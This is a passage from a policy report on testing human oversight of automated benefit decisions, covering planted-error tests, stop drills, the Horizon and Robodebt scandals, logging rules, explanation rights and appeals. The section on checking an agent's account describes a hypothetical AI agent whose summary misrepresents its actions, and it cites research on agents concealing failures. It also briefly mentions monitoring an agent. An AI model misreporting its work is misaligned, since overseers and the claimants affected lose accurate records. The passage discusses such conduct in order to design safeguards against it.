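This method uses real errors, and each one she finds lets the office pay somebody back. But it is slow, she can make mistakes too, and if she knows the officer's decision, she may simply agree with it. The Houston Forensic Science Center avoids this last problem in some firearms cases by hiding the first examiner's notes from the second. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40 such cases.

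### Planting errors

A planted error is a mistake that someone inserts into the system's output to see whether reviewers catch it. Pistillo and colleagues cite two American precedents. Airport screeners see fictitious weapons on their live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the tester already knows.

At the benefits office, someone outside the payments team could take old cases with a settled answer, change the names and dates, and put them in the queue with the wrong recommendation. The software must keep approvals of these test cases from stopping a real payment or sending a real letter.

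Suppose the office redesigns the review step so that officers get 20 minutes per file and see the two dates of birth side by side. They now catch 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 45% to 74%. At that rate, about 40 of the 100 real mistakes in a month would still get through (plausibly 26 to 55), down from 90.

Testing four times as many cases makes the interval about half as wide. If officers caught 96 of 160 planted errors, which is also 60%, the interval would run from about 52% to 67%, and between 33 and 48 mistakes a month would get through. At 25 planted cases a month, though, the larger test would take more than six months.

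### Counting wrongful overrides

An officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 40 planted errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) therefore insists on recording false alarms as well as misses. The test also needs recommendations that the office knows are correct. Suppose officers reject 16 of 160 such recommendations, or 10%. At that rate, they would wrongly reject 40 of the 400 correct recommendations in a normal month, and at €600 each the office would pay out €24,000 it does not owe.

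Gan and Gan combine the two rates in a standard measure of how well someone can tell two things apart:

d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations rejected) − z(share of correct recommendations rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. The officers' d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. Suppose that a year later they reject 80% of the wrong recommendations but also 24% of the correct ones. Their d′ is then about 1.55, almost the same. They have become more willing to reject recommendations but hardly any better at telling which ones are wrong, so the office should not describe the change as better reviewing. It may still prefer the new results, in which officers would catch 20 more mistakes each month and wrongly continue another 56 payments.

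### Drills

A stop button needs a separate test. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company ended the run two and a half hours after that. A drill should therefore separately time how long it takes to notice the problem, get a person to look at it, and stop the system.

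The benefits office could send the duty manager a false alarm without warning, preferably while she is on leave, so that her deputy has to respond. Afterwards, somebody should check that stopping the system also blocked letters and suspensions already in the queue. If an AI agent suspends 25 payments over an eight-hour day, a delay of two and a half hours in stopping it affects about eight people. The drill doesn't test whether anyone would notice a real fault, because the office raises the alarm itself.

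Some test cases should come without a recommendation, to check that officers can still do the work when the tool is off. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. American nuclear regulators already guard against the risk of lost skill by requiring reactor operators to pass an operating test every year and practise abnormal events.

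### How the tests mislead

Reviewers may recognise the planted cases. Between 2015 and 2018, the Houston laboratory completed 901 fake cases that its quality staff had mixed in with real evidence, and analysts spotted 51. Some had handwriting too neat for a police officer, and one had a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold it. One examiner correctly suspected a gun because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a fake and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. It uses their explanations to make better fakes.

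Airports have a bigger problem with realism. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners judge 600 images with planted threats, and the screeners found visible flaws or implausible scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of the images. The airport's screeners normally detected 88% of planted threats, but they may do worse when someone has tried to hide a weapon.

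The office can partly correct for recognition by asking officers to report suspected tests. If they had recognised eight of the 24 planted errors they caught, excluding those eight would leave 16 caught out of 32, or 50%. Officers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones.

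Planted errors can also differ from real ones without anyone noticing. Suppose that, of the 40 planted errors, officers caught 22 of the 30 that confused names and two of the ten that involved foreign pensions. If only 30 of the 100 real mistakes confuse names and the other 70 are as hard to catch as the pension errors, officers would catch 22 + 14, or 36, and miss 64. That number of misses is outside the confidence interval of 26 to 55, which allows only for chance and not for an unrepresentative test.

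Missing information may be especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. This is a reason for the benefits office to include test cases with a document, such as a hospital letter, removed from the file.

Planting errors can also change how people review. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T that appeared in only one display in ten. People tend to miss rare targets, but the students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added displays with planted ones and gave feedback. When there were two possible targets, the students improved mainly on the one planted more often. Planted errors may therefore make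 officers more alert, but the office should vary them, or officers may get better mainly at catching the kind it plants most often. If the office stops planting errors, it should not assume that the last result still holds.

Mitchell and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. An officer who must override 20% of recommendations can pick them at random, and one who must spend ten minutes on each file can leave it open without reading it.

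They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to evaluate staff. An officer who expects punishment for missing a planted error has a reason to hunt for tests, reject too much and warn colleagues. One person's results are also usually too uncertain to justify discipline. An officer who catches four of eight planted errors could have a true detection rate of anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Many airports more sensibly require screeners with low scores to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. The benefits office could do the same once it has enough results for each officer, and it could use the team's results to judge the oversight arrangement itself.

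### Acting on the results

The ICO's guidance asks organisations to write down acceptable error rates and suggests manual review when results fall below them. The office should set its limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. Its rules might look like this, with invented figures:

| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Officers catch 85% of planted errors in a quiet room but 60% in the normal queue | They have the skill but not the time | Hire more officers or have the tool flag fewer cases |
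| Officers catch most confusions of names but few pension errors | They lack knowledge or records for one kind of case | Stop using the tool for that kind of case until they can check it |
| Officers reject wrong and correct recommendations equally often | The review adds nothing | Redesign it, and stop telling claimants that a person has checked |
| Nobody can stop the tool within the agreed time | Someone lacks the authority, or the mechanism does not work | Suspend the tool until a repeat drill succeeds |
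| More people wrongly lose payments than without the tool | The tool does more harm than the officers' review prevents | Withdraw it |

Hospitals could use similar rules. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital committee allows an AI scan-reading tool only for certain groups of patients, and a senior doctor suspends it for the conditions where it fails.

The office must decide who bears the burden of proof when results are uncertain. Suppose it will accept at most 50 wrongly stopped payments a month. The smaller test gives an estimate of 40, but its range extends to 55, which is over the limit. Since claimants suffer if the office is too optimistic, it should treat this as a failure until it has better evidence. The larger test would pass because its whole range, 33 to 48, is within the limit.

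To decide whether to withdraw the tool, the office should compare the mistakes made with it to those officers make without it. In the earlier illustration, officers without the tool wrongly stopped 130 payments a month. Even hurried officers using the tool let only 90 mistakes through, so withdrawing it would have hurt more claimants than it helped. But if a faulty update raised wrong recommendations to 350 a month, officers who catch 60% of them would let 140 through, and the office should go back to working without the tool.

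## Keeping records, giving reasons and hearing appeals

The benefits office can use tests to estimate how many mistakes get through, but not to identify the people they hurt. Those claimants often know that something is wrong. Marta knows she has no job, although nobody at the office has noticed. But she can prove the mistake only if she learns that the tool used somebody else's employment record, and she can get it corrected only if someone has the power to demand an answer from the office. To judge the office's conduct, a forum in Bovens's sense must be able to find out about it.

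Two scandals, in Britain and Australia, lasted for years partly because people could not find out how a computer had produced the figures used against them. One system was accounting software and the other compared two sets of income figures and did simple arithmetic, so neither was AI in the modern sense.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run the branches, had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, some paid from their savings and others went on trial. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people based on its data. The Post Office, which could bring private prosecutions, prosecuted about 700 of them itself. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010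 while eight weeks pregnant and did not clear her name until 2021.

English prosecutors who relied on computer records once had to prove that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission consulted on dropping this requirement, and the Post Office supported the change because it found the rule "somewhat onerous", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999. Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts it. A defendant can rebut the presumption, but usually only with evidence from inside the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that the Post Office could get such evidence from Fujitsu, while the subpostmasters could only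 point to their shortfalls.

The role of the presumption is easy to exaggerate. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its writer knows of no case in which anyone quoted it against a subpostmaster. The old rule was also weaker than it sounds. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, and a confident witness from Fujitsu might have satisfied the rule too. The worse failure was in disclosure, the prosecution's duty to hand over material that could help the defence.

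Disclosure would have shown that Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and that its engineers could change a branch's accounts remotely without telling the subpostmaster. With the log, Misra's expert could have checked whether any known fault fitted her figures. Days before her trial, one of the Post Office's lawyers received a note about a bug in Horizon, but Misra's defence did not.

Disclosure would also have shown her how many others were in the same position. Convictions averaged six a year in the seven years before Horizon, and Computer Weekly puts the later increase at 766%, which means about 52 a year. Either subpostmasters had suddenly become much less honest or something was wrong with the new system. Only the Post Office could see the total, and it told many of those who complained that nobody else had the problem. Eventually 555 subpostmasters sued together, and in December 2019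 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords, in a debate published by Parallel Parliament, that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence.

The presumption still applies after the scandal. An amendment recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) would have abolished it. Courts could still have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or they were satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment in March 2026, trusting the minister to address the problem through court rules. Earlier governments had argued that almost every criminal case relies on computer evidence, so a change could cause great delays. Baroness Kidron replied that something so pervasive cannot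 remain "above the law" (Parallel Parliament). Lord Arbuthnot, citing a letter from the minister, added that France, Germany and India all require more proof and that their criminal courts still function.

On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. The withdrawn amendment would not have required this, because it exempted unchallenged evidence. The draft, which concerns Part 20 of the rules, on hearsay, is much more modest than the amendment. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* describes it as encouraging compliance with existing conditions. The committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, do not amend Part 20.

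### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. The amount a person could claim depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. If the yearly figure did not match what the person had reported, the scheme could spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and treat the average as their actual earnings.

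Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$6,500. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Her average income is 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.
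2. With that income, her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.
3. She therefore seems to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850.

She owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

Before the scheme, officers who found a discrepancy would normally ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt left claimants to find the payslips themselves. If they did not answer, or could no longer find payslips from years earlier, the system used the average, and they had to disprove a debt that the government had not established. At its height, the scheme raised roughly 20,000 discrepancies a week, about as many as officers had previously examined in a year.

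The scheme needed someone to find out what each person had earned in each fortnight. Putting an officer back at the end of the process would not have been enough, because the arithmetic was correct. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging had not established a debt owed by Deanna Amato, who had challenged it.

In a class action in 2021, the same court put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and had to pay it back. It also settled the class action for A$112 million, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

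The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It did not stop at blaming the departments:

- Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejects this finding.
- Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, had known that the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.
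- Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

Holmes could make such findings because the departments had kept their papers. In 2014, government lawyers had advised in writing that averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation, but the proposal that reached cabinet omitted this advice. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct. She had already resigned, so the commission could not punish her.

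These cases resemble AI cases mostly in the position of the person affected. Like the subpostmasters, Marta faces an organisation that trusts its system, holds all the records and expects her to prove the system wrong. AI can make that harder to do. Anyone who knew how Robodebt worked could check a debt with a calculator, but knowing that an office uses a neural network does not let a claimant check its decision.

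### What the office has to record

To work out what the record must contain, the office can start with the questions Marta would ask.

| Marta's question | What the office must keep | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| What did you think you knew about me? | The input, as it was on the day | Earnings of a woman with another date of birth |
| What judged my case? | The system's version and settings | Which other cases the same version handled |
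| What did it conclude? | The output, with any reasons and confidence level | "Stop payment", with a low estimated chance of error |
| Could the officer have noticed? | What the reviewer saw on the screen | Earnings, but no date of birth |
| Why did he agree? | His reasons | Whether he looked at anything except the earnings |
| Did he really consider it? | The time he took, and his workload that day | Three minutes, in a queue of 500 cases |
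| Who could have prevented this? | Who had the power to reject the case or suspend the tool, and what warnings they had received | Whether the duty manager knew about similar complaints |

Software can save everything in the table except the officer's reasons, which he has to write himself. At one minute per case, writing them would take more than eight of his 25 hours a month. If the office gives him no extra time, he will probably paste in the same sentence 500 times, and Marta would not learn his reasons from it.

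The office has to save the input and what the officer's screen showed when the decision is made. If it looks up Marta's employment record six months later, somebody may have corrected the record by then, and the officer would seem to have ignored a date of birth that he never saw. Recording his workload next to his review time also protects him, because a file that showed only that he spent three minutes on the case would make him look careless.

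Horizon shows why individual files are not enough. The office also needs a register of known faults, complaints and successful appeals. It should have to disclose the relevant entries to anyone who appeals, so that claimants don't each have to discover the name-matching fault alone.

### Checking an agent's account of its work

If an AI agent handled the case, its own summary is the most convenient record but the least reliable. Suppose the agent writes that it confirmed Marta's earnings with her employer, informed her and suspended the payment. The mail server's log shows an email to the employer, but the agent suspended the payment four minutes later, before any reply. The log also shows that the message to Marta bounced. An appeal panel that read only the summary would conclude that the office had treated her fairly.

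Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports or misrepresented what a tool had returned. An agent can also leave out a failure without being deceptive, because a summary has to omit things, and the one failed step in 20 may be among them. The agent's written reasoning is not a safe substitute for its report, since models often leave out what influenced them.

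The raw action log should therefore come from the systems that the agent acts on, such as the mail server and the payment system, where the agent cannot edit it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such logs are long, dense and scattered over components that can change or disappear, so the office has to copy them to one place as the work happens. Nobody could read 10,000 steps a month, but a program can do most of the comparison. It would check that every action in the summary has a matching log entry, and that every letter and suspension in the log appears in the summary. People can then read the mismatches, a random sample, and the full log of any case the claimant appeals.

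Even a complete log shows only what the agent did. It may show that the agent opened the wrong employment record, but not why it chose that one. The missing reason usually matters less in an appeal, because Marta can win by showing that the record is not hers.

### Rights to the record and to an explanation

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and let the deployer monitor the system. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months. But Article 12 concerns the system, so an office could comply without recording the officer's reasons or what was on the screen. The article requires the log to identify the people who verified a result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification. Six months is also short, since a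 claimant who is ill or homeless may take a year to appeal, and Misra had to wait more than ten years to clear her name.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when it bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system used for purposes such as public benefits. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to hand over its logs, but it could hardly explain the decision truthfully without consulting them.

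Marta probably cannot use either provision yet. Article 12 is one of the postponed rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk category, so it probably will not help anyone before December 2027.

The GDPR already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The agency cited trade secrecy and would not properly explain the assessment.

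The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

That kind of explanation helps someone with a low score, who may learn that an old unpaid bill made the difference. It could easily fail to help Marta. The office could truthfully tell her, "We would have continued your payment if you had earned less," but she earned nothing. She needs to see the data as well as the logic, and the GDPR entitles her to get a copy of the data the office holds about her and to have mistakes corrected.

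The ruling also applies only to decisions that count as automated. If a court accepted that the officer had really decided Marta's case, she would have to rely on Article 86 or national law instead. A three-minute review could therefore reduce the explanation an office owes, unless the reasoning in the SCHUFA case extends to the tool's recommendations.

### Trade secrets, privacy and opaque models

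A company cannot refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court required a company that makes this claim to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

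This protects a provider from having to publish its source code, which few claimants want. It does not help if the deployer never had the information. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* describes this problem for prosecutors who use AI to sort millions of documents. The developer's choices about training data and ranking affect which documents the system treats as relevant, but those choices may be commercially sensitive and unavailable even to the prosecutor. The benefits office should refuse to buy a tool on those terms. Its contract should require the provider to explain the tool to an appeal body, in confidence where necessary.

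Secrecy is easier to justify when disclosure would help people cheat. If the office published the exact amount of undeclared income that triggers a check, some claimants would stay just below it. The office can keep the threshold from the public and show it to the appeal body. But it has no such reason to hide from Marta which employer she supposedly works for.

Privacy is a more awkward limit, because the employment record belongs to another woman. The office can show Marta the employer's name and tell her that the date of birth differs from hers, without revealing the other woman's salary or address. An independent reviewer can see both records in full. Privacy is also a reason not to keep everything forever, since the files contain medical letters and bank details. A sensible rule would be to keep each file until the deadline for appeals has passed and any appeal is over, and to keep the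 fault register, without names, for much longer.

Even the provider may be unable to say why an opaque model recommended a stop. The office can still test the model by changing one fact at a time, but only if it can run the version that handled the case. If the provider has deleted that version, the office may end up testing a different system, so the contract should also require the provider to preserve old versions. Some models give different answers to the same input. Suppose the office runs a saved case 20 times and gets "stop" 13 times and "continue" seven times. The original recommendation then depended partly on luck, so no explanation of it would be very satisfying, and the appeal body should decide the case from the evidence alone. Officials should not make a decision they cannot support without the model's output.

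### What a working appeal needs

Someone other than the original decision-maker must hear the appeal. In the Horizon cases the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, so nobody with access to the records had a reason to doubt them. The benefits officer would be tempted to defend his own approval, and a colleague who saw only the same screen would probably repeat his mistake. The reviewer needs the full record, enough time, and the authority to restore the payment. If Marta is still dissatisfied, she should be able to appeal to a tribunal outside the office.

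The office should also have to prove its case. Peers asked during the British debate how someone without access to a system could show that it was wrong, and the fairest answer is that they should not have to. Marta should say what she disputes, and the office should then produce the evidence that she has a job. If it has lost the record, she should win. The EU's product liability rules already take a similar approach to companies that withhold evidence. Britain has had to adopt a milder version for subpostmasters who have little evidence of their losses. The Department for Business and Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* says that they must still show that a shortfall probably occurred, but that they may sometimes need less evidence than usual.

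An appeal should pause the decision's effects. Otherwise, Marta may win only after losing her home. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before the state stopped their payments. One objection is that people will appeal just to keep the money coming. Suppose the office stops payments to 500 people, 100 of them wrongly, and an appeal takes two months. Of those 100 people, 60 appeal, as do 40 of the other 400. At €600 a month, the pause lets the 60 keep €72,000 that the office owes them. The other 40 receive €48,000 to which they are not entitled, and the office may recover only part of it. Deciding appeals in one month would halve the €48,000 without hurting anybody.

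Finally, a successful appeal must lead the office to correct similar cases. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in several individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, which continued for more than two years. The rulings were not public, so other people with the same kind of debt did not hear of them. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) calls for organisations to monitor outcomes after deployment, partly because users and outside groups often find the failures. Appeals are one of the best sources of information about failures, but somebody has to be responsible for acting on it.

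Britain eventually overturned the Horizon convictions as a group, through a 2024 Act of Parliament. By 30 September 2026 it had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*). But the Act did not cover convictions based on older software. In May 2026 the Post Office was contesting three appeals against such convictions, although its chairman had told MPs that legislation should overturn them (Computer Weekly, *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals*). The government's benefits department had also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and its review of those cases was still unfinished in July (Computer Weekly, *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, 2026).

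The benefits office could act much faster because the fault in its tool is easy to search for. If the tool confuses 30 people a month with someone of the same name, and one in ten of them appeals successfully, a year of appeals corrects 36 cases and leaves 324 uncorrected. The office can find the remaining people by comparing the dates of birth in its saved inputs, and it should repay them without waiting for them to complain.
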